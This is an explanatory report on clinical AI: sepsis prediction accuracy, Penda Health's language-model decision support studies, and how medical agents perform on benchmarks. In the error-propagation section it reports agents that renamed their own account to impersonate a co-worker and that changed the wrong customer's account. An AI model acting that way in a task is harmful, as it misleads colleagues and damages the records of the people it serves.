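Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. At each health system, they set the model's threshold so that it flagged 60% of the sepsis cases.

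| Health system | Threshold score | AUC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 was more accurate than version 1 at all four sites, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon or Emory, because fewer of its patients had sepsis. The threshold scores differ widely, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

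These figures count each patient once, at the first score above the threshold. A patient at Michigan typically had 93 scores during a stay. When the researchers judged every score separately, they found that staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours. The software can reduce this burden by suppressing further alerts for some hours after each one.

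The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues didn't test whether version 2 saves lives. It also left out patients who already had sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### How a model's accuracy changes after its introduction

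A model's formula reflects the patients and habits of the place and time its data came from. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch hospital's attempt to use TREWScore, an earlier American score for patients in intensive care. Differences in the patients, the available measurements and the definition of the outcome made this difficult.

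The same differences can develop within one hospital over time. A new cancer unit changes the mix of patients. A new laboratory machine may give slightly higher readings, and a campaign to start antibiotics sooner changes what an antibiotic order indicates about a patient. The relation between the inputs and the disease then differs from that in the training data, even though the model has not changed.

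Technical faults can also be harder to spot in a predictive model than in a rule. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, a change in a drug's code stopped a thyroid alert from appearing. A similar change to a blood test's code could remove one of a predictive model's inputs, but the model might still calculate a score for every patient. Its alerts might become less accurate with little change in their number.

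Acting on the predictions also changes the data that hospitals later use to judge the model. In the earlier example, the model correctly flagged 40 of 50 patients. Suppose doctors treat ten of those 40 so early that their organs never fail, and the hospital therefore never records them as having sepsis. The record now shows 30 correct alerts out of 135, so the successful treatment has lowered the apparent share of correct alerts from 30% to 22%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version may give lower scores to the kind of patient who needed early treatment.

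The bias can also make a model look better than it is. The definition of sepsis in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study required signs of organ dysfunction, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, helping the patient meet the definition. During the study, doctors saw alerts from version 2 but not version 1, so this effect could have made version 2 look better. The effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four health systems.

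Hospitals can avoid much of this problem by first running a new model without showing staff its scores, which tests how accurate the scores are. To find out whether the alerts help patients, a hospital needs a comparison group, preferably one chosen at random.

### What language models add

A sepsis model takes a fixed list of inputs and outputs one number. A large language model can read a doctor's notes and answer an open question, such as what is missing from a treatment plan. It generates its answer piece by piece from patterns in its training text. Developers don't have to write a separate rule or train a separate model for each disease.

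Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used both rules and a language model. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, and who diagnose and prescribe on their own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda added decision trees for some common conditions to its patient records in 2019 and 2020. Together with other quality measures, these raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules couldn't cover the variety of problems a clinical officer sees in a day.

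In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult. When a clinician pressed a button, the tool sent the visit's notes to a language model and displayed the model's comments. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024, when the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4%. In one case the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude.

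Such errors are hard to recognise because they read as fluently as correct advice. A sepsis score has a known rate of false alarms at each threshold, but a language model's statement about a drug comes with no comparable figure. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review, found reports of fabricated or contradictory content in 10 of 31 studies and of unsafe recommendations in 10, though some studies may be in both groups.

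The physicians judged that 99% of AI Consult's responses agreed with local guidelines, but that 7.8% contained at least one potentially harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug. Most of these concerns were minor. In 67 of the 115 cases with a potentially harmful recommendation, the clinicians' final notes included all or part of it, although follow-up found no resulting injury. The physicians also had safety concerns about the clinicians' first notes in 37% of visits, and the tool's advice reduced the risk in 118 visits.

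Penda's earlier internal audit of 100 consultations had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, a random sample of 100 would almost always contain at least one case, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. A hospital that relies on a small internal audit may therefore underestimate how often its system gives unsafe advice.

For the fictional patient with low potassium, a language model could point out the worsening kidney function and the colleague's order even if no one had written a rule about either. But the software would have to include those facts in the text it sent to the model. Otherwise, the model might write a fluent recommendation for another 30 mmol. Unlike a rule, a language model can also give different answers when asked the same question again. One Penda clinician complained that AI Consult kept changing its approach to a patient's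 treatment.

### The Penda Health study

Penda redesigned AI Consult in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. Whenever a clinician moved on from an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sent GPT-4o the notes, information about Penda and a summary of clinical guidelines. The model returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green meant no concerns, and yellow marked advice the clinician could choose to open. Red produced a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

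These colours serve as a threshold, but Penda set them with written instructions and examples instead of a number. Its staff wrote examples to ensure that missing vital signs would always produce a red alert. They relaxed the standard for missing details in a patient's history after early versions interrupted clinicians too often. Another early fault was that acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check, which sometimes produced another alert.

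To test the new version, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to it. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could see what it would have advised. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. A third of the treatment plans that ended on a green light still contained an error by the physicians' standards.

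The ratings have two weaknesses. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The physicians also judged written notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of quality of care, because those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones.

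How Penda introduced the tool seems to have mattered a great deal. In the first month, clinicians received training but little further encouragement, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which is compatible with no effect. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach others, discussed real cases in training sessions and showed clinicians how their use of the alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

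But Penda also improved the software during that first month, because responses had become slow as more clinicians used the tool and red alerts weren't always visible. The study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of these fixes. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it.

They may also have learned from it. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while the rate in the other group hardly changed.

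### The randomised trial

A trial designed mainly to measure patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. An expert panel judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

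Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction partly because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

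The trial found no clear benefit to patients, although it doesn't rule out a small one. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would probably take more than 100,000 patients. The control group may also have benefited from the tool, since its members worked alongside colleagues who had it and some had probably used an earlier version.

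Clinicians' notes improved with AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure showed no clear change. The language model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group.

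This pattern resembles the older trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, in which decision support changed what clinicians did far more than it changed patients' health. It contrasts with results on written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that language models outscored local clinicians in Kenya and Rwanda. A written case supplies the relevant facts and ends with the model's answer, whereas a clinician in a clinic must ask the right questions, enter the answers, read the advice and persuade the patient to follow the plan.

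Clinicians often didn't complete that process. The trial's experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered no incentives to use the tool, so it better reflects ordinary use. A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but that alone wouldn't make clinicians act on it.

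Advice from a language model can greatly benefit a patient. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect (Michigan Public, 2026). She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. She said that without the tool she would have sent the child home.

Two patients in the 2025 study died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group without access to AI Consult. The tool produced several red alerts that nobody at the clinic could see. The other was an infant with fever, vomiting and low blood oxygen, seen during the first month by a clinician who did have access. AI Consult recommended oxygen and a new check of the child's breathing, but Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician ever saw the alerts.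 The software could not order oxygen or call for help. Korom and colleagues suggest that future versions might include agents that carry out actions in the record after a clinician confirms them.

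## How a clinical agent works

In Penda Health's AI Consult, ordinary software decided when to call the language model and which parts of the record to send it. The model only wrote a comment. In a clinical agent, the model's output also determines which result to look up, whether to look further, what to change and when to stop.

### The loop

Most clinical agents follow some version of this procedure:

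```
receive the goal, the list of tools and the limits
repeat
    read the current state: the goal and all results so far
    plan the next step
    if the results satisfy the goal, report and finish
    if a person needs to decide, escalate and stop
    if the run has hit a limit, stop
    make a tool call
    observe the result and add it to the state
    revise the plan
```

The language model does only the planning and can't open a record itself. It produces a text request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a patient number and the code for a potassium test. An ordinary program, called the framework, runs the request and adds the result to the text the model receives on its next turn.

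*PhysicianBench* describes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. Let s_t be the entire contents of the patient record at turn t, a_t the tool call the agent makes and o_t the result it gets back. The agent chooses a_t using only its instructions and the earlier results, o_1 to o_(t−1). The record then changes according to a fixed function T:

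s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t)

A write action changes the record, but a call that only reads does not, so after a read s_(t+1) equals s_t. The process is "partially observable" because the agent never sees all of s_t. In the fictional potassium case, the worsened kidney function and the colleague's order are in the record from the start, but they can affect the agent's choices only if the agent makes a call that returns them.

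### Memory, tools and stopping

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the framework resends the instructions and the task history at every turn. That history can grow very long, and frameworks often shorten it. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, cut off each search result at 6,000 characters in their tests of small models. A list of 220 medication orders, the average for a patient in MedAgentBench, would run well past that limit. Any order beyond the cut would be missing from the agent's state even though the search had found it.

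Some agents also carry notes from one task to the next. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a version of the MedAgentBench agent that adds an instruction to its memory after each failure, so later attempts can avoid the same mistake.

An agent can see and change only what its tools allow. *PhysicianBench* provides 14 tools, and those that write to the record can add entries but not remove them. An agent with only these tools could warn someone about the colleague's potassium order but could not cancel it.

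A *PhysicianBench* agent stops when it gives a final answer, has used 100 turns or the framework detects that it is stuck in a loop. These limits prevent endless runs but have little to do with patient safety. Baydili and colleagues therefore call for explicit stop rules before any invasive, costly or other high-consequence action.

An agent also has to stop when the record can't settle the question, and current systems do this too rarely. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested 16 agentic systems, and all of them gave definite answers to cases they should have deferred.

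### The potassium case, call by call

Suppose an agent's goal is to check a patient's latest potassium level and replace potassium according to the hospital's instructions. It may read the record, place orders and send messages. The case is invented, including the times and kidney results below. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

In a safe run, the agent makes five calls:

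| Call | Request | Result | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the latest potassium | 3.2 mmol/L at 06:00 | Replacement is due, so check that the standard dose is safe |
| 2 | Read recent kidney tests | Creatinine 80 µmol/L yesterday, 190 at 11:00 today | Don't use the standard dose |
| 3 | Read active medication orders | Potassium 30 mmol by mouth, ordered at 09:30 | Find out whether the patient has had it |
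| 4 | Read the list of doses given | No potassium today | Someone should review the order before a nurse gives it |
| 5 | Send the responsible doctor an urgent message | Message delivered | Escalate and stop |

The message lists the three findings and suggests a repeat potassium test. Sending it is the only write action in the run, and it doesn't change the patient's treatment. A nurse could still give the 30 mmol before the doctor reads the message, so the escalation works only if somebody responds in time.

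In a shorter, unsafe run, the agent reads the potassium level, calculates a dose of 30 mmol, creates the order and reports that it has finished. The patient now has two orders totalling 60 mmol. No call failed and the arithmetic is correct, but the agent never requested the kidney tests or the existing orders, so nothing in its history would lead it to revise the plan.

The agent could also look for the colleague's order and miss it. If it searches under the code for potassium tablets but the colleague ordered a liquid, the search will return an empty list, just as it would if the record had no potassium order.

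The hospital could sensibly add both checks to the agent's instructions, but the agent would then work much like a rule, because somebody would have to think of each check in advance. An agent is more useful when it runs a relevant check that nobody listed, such as looking up the magnesium level in the case PSNet describes.

### What counts as an agent

Baydili and colleagues define an agentic system as one that pursues an explicit goal, keeps track of the state of its task and interacts with its surroundings repeatedly, using each result to choose what to do next. Using several models, outside tools or a series of language model steps isn't enough to meet their definition. They separately assess how much the system may do without a person's approval.

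An automated insulin pump nearly meets this definition, even though it has no language model. Every few minutes it reads a glucose sensor, allows for the insulin it has recently delivered and adjusts the flow to keep the patient's glucose near a target. It has a goal, a state and a repeated cycle, and nobody approves each dose. But Baydili and colleagues also expect an agent to plan and to select among tools or actions, and a simple pump has one sensor and one thing it can adjust. On a strict reading, it is an automatic controller rather than an agent. Its developers can test its formula across the whole range of glucose readings, but they could not test an open-ended agent on every input it might receive.

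A fixed pipeline isn't an agent, however many language models it uses, because no result changes which step comes next. For example, one model might summarise a patient's notes, another suggest diagnoses and a third compare them with guidelines, always in that order. If the developers let the last model send the case back for another search when something is missing, the pipeline has a loop and begins to qualify as an agent.

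A chatbot that searches the web meets the definition of an agent if it checks whether the results are sufficient and keeps searching until it can answer, even though it can only read information. A chatbot that runs a single search and summarises the results is not an agent.

An agent that may only draft orders is still an agent, because it chooses its own steps. Baydili and colleagues are not quite consistent on this point. Their definition treats autonomy as separate from agency, but they later describe drafting an order and placing one as different levels of agency.

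These cases support the objection that "agentic" marks a difference of degree. People also use the word loosely. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, complain that the medical literature often confuses agents with predictive models, rule-based alerts and chatbots. They argue that agents are a separate class of system and not just an extension of older tools, but their definition requires an agent to monitor patients continuously and learn from feedback. The agents in *PhysicianBench* do neither, since each starts with a fresh copy of a record and stops when its task is over, yet they fit the definition from Baydili and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes agents as able to work "with minimal supervision", which would exclude an agent that is only allowed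 to draft.

Since the definitions differ, a more useful test is whether a product's developers can list, before it runs, every sequence of steps it could take. They can for a fixed pipeline. A *PhysicianBench* agent, however, chooses among 14 tools and makes an average of 27 calls per task. That allows more than 10^30 sequences, even before counting variations in the content of each call. Most of them would make no sense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test individually.

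### Rules, predictions and agents compared

The table describes typical systems of each kind.

| | Rule-based system | Predictive model | Clinical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A set event, such as a new test result | A schedule or new data | A goal from a person, or an event that triggers one |
| What it can read | The items named in its conditions | A fixed list of inputs | Anything its tools can reach, if it asks |
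| What it outputs | An alert, a suggestion or a set action | A probability or score | A series of tool calls, which may include write actions, and a report |
| What ends the task | The last condition or action | The calculation of the score | A final answer, an escalation or a limit |
| Is the path known beforehand? | Yes, someone can read it in the rules | Yes, the same calculation runs each time | No, each result can change the next step |
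| What developers must test | Every condition, values around each threshold, and the links to local data | Accuracy on local patients, the alert threshold and changes over time | Whole runs, repeated runs, the final state of the record, and behaviour when data are missing or tools fail |

An agent's flexibility has to justify this extra testing. Baydili and colleagues argue that an agent should be compared with the strongest simpler system that can do the same job, as well as with a language model working alone. For the potassium task, the simpler system might be the earlier hand-written rule with two added checks, which would handle this patient correctly every time. An agent is more useful when the task requires searching notes or when the next question depends on the last answer.

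### MedAgentBench

MedAgentBench, the test environment from Jiang and colleagues that includes the potassium task, has 300 tasks of ten types. *Medmarks* reports that two internal medicine physicians wrote the tasks and that an agent has eight rounds to complete each one. Five types require only reading. In another, the agent records a measurement, and in another it requests a service, such as a referral. In the remaining three, the agent should place an order only if a laboratory result is abnormal or out of date, so the right action is sometimes to order nothing.

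The best model in the original 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks, and GPT-4o completed 64%. Researchers later gave the agent better instructions, worked examples, a memory of its failures and tools for arithmetic and formatting. With these changes, GPT-4.1 completed 91%, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues. The memory may help less in a hospital because the benchmark has only ten types of task, so a lesson from one failure applies directly to many nearly identical tasks.

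*Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, July 2026), from the company Actava AI, is the newest comparison. It reports scores of 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. Actava's own medical model scored 94.0%, a lead over Claude of about one task in 300. Actava had trained it on artificial examples of the kinds of write action that earlier versions got wrong. More importantly, several general-purpose models now complete about nine in ten of these short tasks.

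The original benchmark tests reading more thoroughly than writing. It sends an agent's read requests to the simulated record but never carries out the writes. Jiang and colleagues skipped the writes because the record server took about 90 seconds to start, and resetting it after each task would have been slow. When the agent submits an order, the software checks only that the text has a valid format, then reports success. A separate program grades the request.

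The agent may therefore get a success message for an order that a real record system would reject. Because the result it observes is misleading, it has no reason to correct the order. Chen and colleagues ran the tasks against a working record server and found that faulty writes were the main type of failure. Their starting model often chose the right clinical action but left out a required field or used the wrong code, so the server rejected the request.

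A single score can also hide how much an agent's actions vary. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 of the tasks that can involve writing five times each, with identical inputs, on two small open models. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. With the larger model at the higher temperature, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks in which it placed any. In 26 of them it placed an order in some runs but not others, and in 28 the orders it placed differed between runs in a code, dose or similar detail. For 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave every run the same failing grade even though the orders differed.

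These rates are weak evidence about the leading models, which are far larger. Even the smaller of the two models varied much less at the low temperature, placing different orders in only 3 of 20 tasks. The method is still useful for any agent, because a hospital that tests an agent only once per task can't tell whether the agent will place the same order the next time.

### Longer tasks

*PhysicianBench* checks the patient record after the agent finishes, and an order counts only if it is in the record. The 100 tasks come from real written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. An agent may have to search several years of records, interpret the findings, place orders and write a plan. Each task has between six and seven checkpoints on average, and the agent must pass all of them to complete it. Programs check the orders, but another language model grades much of the reasoning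 and writing, so some of the scores depend on that model's judgement.

Three models have results on both benchmarks:

| Model | MedAgentBench | *PhysicianBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best *PhysicianBench* score of the 12 models tested, and it was still first on the leaderboard in June 2026. More capable models have come out since and may score higher, so its score shows how hard these tasks were for models in the first half of 2026. Gemini did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on short tasks but far worse on long ones, where errors at individual steps accumulate. A high score on a test of short tasks, such as MedAgentBench, is therefore poor evidence that an agent can manage a whole consultation.

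GPT-5.5 completed 57.4% of the tasks in at least one of its three runs, but only 28% in all three. A clinician who saw one successful run could easily overestimate how reliable the model was.

About half of all failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning. In a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the agents rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, they reached roughly the right conclusion but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. When an agent failed to carry out an action, it had usually described the correct order in its note but not created it. A doctor who read only the note would think the patient was about to get the treatment.

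Agents seem to do better when they look at more of the record. On the tasks where GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.6, it made many more tool calls, and its statements matched the record more closely. Opus said one patient wasn't taking a type of stomach acid drug that was on the medication list. But extra calls aren't enough, since Kimi-K2.6 averaged 42.4 calls per task, about the same as GPT-5.5, and completed far fewer tasks.

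An agent can also reach the right answer after a poor investigation. Scale Labs reports that the best system in CliniCARE-Bench was correct in 76.1% of cases. When the graders also required a sound investigation, the systems' scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and their ranking changed. In the potassium case, an agent that ordered nothing because its search for the potassium result failed would look as safe as one that ordered nothing because it found the kidney problem.

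### Sequential diagnosis and MAI-DxO

Diagnosis depends heavily on what the agent chooses to find out next and when it stops looking. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent begins with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

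Another language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the agent requests. If the agent orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials, it replied that such results weren't available, which revealed that the agent was following the wrong line of investigation. The software also adds up the estimated cost of the tests, so an agent can't order everything without doing badly on cost.

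Microsoft's agent for this test is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It has one language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests when they would be just as informative.
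- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel gives a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold. Otherwise, it asks another question or orders another test. MAI-DxO is an agent because of this loop, not because of the number of doctors on the panel.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, which used the same model, considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. It then confirmed the diagnosis with targeted tests, for a total cost of $795.

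Over all the cases, the difference was mostly in cost:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, most of the accuracy came from the model itself. The panel made a larger difference with weaker models. The comparison with physicians is less fair than it looks because all 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and they could not use search engines or other online sources. They also worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while the table gives the AI systems' results for all 304.

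*Science* published a newer version of the study in October 2026, in which MAI-DxO's accuracy was 83%. Generalists scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, as 박 reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). Access to references reduced MAI-DxO's advantage from nearly four times the doctors' accuracy to just over twice. On a separate set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the results depend heavily on the underlying model and that MAI-DxO's gains were limited in emergencies.

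All of this took place in a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish any effect on patients. A simulated biopsy can't cause bleeding, so the test reflects the harm of unnecessary procedures only through their price. The journal cases include no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have one. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with doctors' at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If the comparison included emergency department patients, many would have minor illnesses, and a long search for a rare disease could do them more harm than good.

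## How errors arise and spread over many steps

One wrong step can be enough to make an agent fail a task, so long tasks demand very accurate steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors are independent of each other and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing ten steps without an error is:

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

The agent therefore fails almost one task in five. *PhysicianBench* tasks take an average of 27 tool calls, and at the same error rate per step the agent would complete only 58% of them without an error. To reach 95%, it would have to get 99.8% of its steps right.

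Neither assumption holds in practice. Agents and people correct some errors. If they catch half of them in time, the effective error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 82% to 90%. Errors also aren't independent, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. The formula treats a task as failed after one error, so further errors can't lower the 82%, but in a hospital they can turn a small mistake into a dangerous one.

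### Repair and spread

Agents can recover from many isolated faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 non-clinical tasks, such as booking travel, and made one tool call go wrong in each test run. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, the agents reached the expected result about as often as in runs without a fault. Only the loss of a tool clearly reduced recovery. However, each fault happened only once and later calls worked normally, which made recovery easier.

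An early misreading can do more lasting damage. Suppose the potassium agent mistakes yesterday's normal creatinine result for today's. It will then choose the standard dose without alerting a doctor and write in the notes that the patient's kidneys are healthy. Each step follows from the one before, so a reviewer who checked only the agent's reasoning would find nothing wrong after the first mistake.

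Language models can also make more mistakes when the text they receive contains their own earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that telling a model to check its own work didn't fully remove this effect. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but that would work poorly for a clinical agent because the kidney result might be in one of the missing turns. Newer models may be less prone to the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

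Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on non-clinical tasks. The error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the history contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

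These figures come only from failures, so they don't show how often agents correct their mistakes. They also depend on tracing done by a language model. Even so, they suggest that collecting more data won't help much if the agent doesn't use it to revise its plan.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a co-worker named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A clinical agent could make a similar mistake by sending a potassium warning to a doctor who has gone off duty, then treating the problem as handled.

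### Stale, missing and mismatched data

In the potassium case, the kidney result that rules out the standard dose arrived at 11:00. An agent that ran at 10:30 would have found only the previous day's normal result. It could have made every appropriate check and still ordered too much potassium. It would have caught the error only if something had prompted it to look again before the nurse gave the dose.

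Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies of medical agents and found that in about 92% of them, a new event could not start the agent.

An agent can also use data from the right patient but the wrong period. *ClinLens* (2026) tested agents that analyse clinical data. Of 1,010 results, 89.0% passed the check for the right patient, but only 5.8% also passed the check for the right episode of care. One error was creating duplicate links between chest X-rays and hospital admissions. These were data analysis tasks, so the figure doesn't predict how often an agent would misread a chart on a ward. It does show that matching the patient isn't enough, since a creatinine result from last year's admission is useless for setting today's dose.

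Sometimes a tool hides information the agent needs. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on customer accounts in a simulated shop. When a search returned only one of two matching customers, many agents changed that customer's account, even if it was the wrong one. Showing every match reduced the problem. A hospital search that returns only the first of two patients with the same name could cause the same error, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily avoid it.

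### Anchoring and missed contraindications in RealICU

*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found two related errors in agents that advise on intensive care. One is anchoring, which means holding to an early interpretation after later evidence has contradicted it. The other is recommending a treatment before ruling out contraindications, the conditions that make it dangerous for a particular patient.

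The team selected 930 half-hour periods from 94 intensive care stays in a public research database. At least two of five senior physicians reviewed each period, knowing what happened to the patient afterwards. They identified the actions likely to help within an hour and listed "red flags", actions that could harm that patient. The agent saw only the data available at the time and recommended up to five actions. This design avoids assuming that the treating clinicians' actions were correct.

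Hit@5 is the share of periods in which at least one of the agent's top five recommendations matches an action the physicians endorsed. The harmful-recommendation rate is the share of recommendations that match a red flag, averaged across patients. Both measures can rise together, because if one of five recommendations is right and two match red flags, the period counts as a hit even though 40% of the recommendations are potentially harmful.

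Shen and colleagues built ICU-Evo, an agent that keeps a structured memory of recent measurements, trends, critical events, summaries and hypotheses about the patient. They compared it with simpler systems, including a retrieval baseline that looks up the five most relevant earlier periods. The table gives Hit@5 first, then the harmful-recommendation rate.

| What the model receives | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
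|---|---|---|
| Current half-hour only | 0.380 / 0.165 | 0.395 / 0.151 |
| All earlier data | 0.404 / 0.298 | 0.259 / 0.137 |
| Retrieved periods | 0.480 / 0.234 | 0.496 / 0.216 |
| Summary and current half-hour | not reported | 0.525 / 0.081 |
| ICU-Evo's memory | 0.676 / 0.473 | 0.676 / 0.300 |

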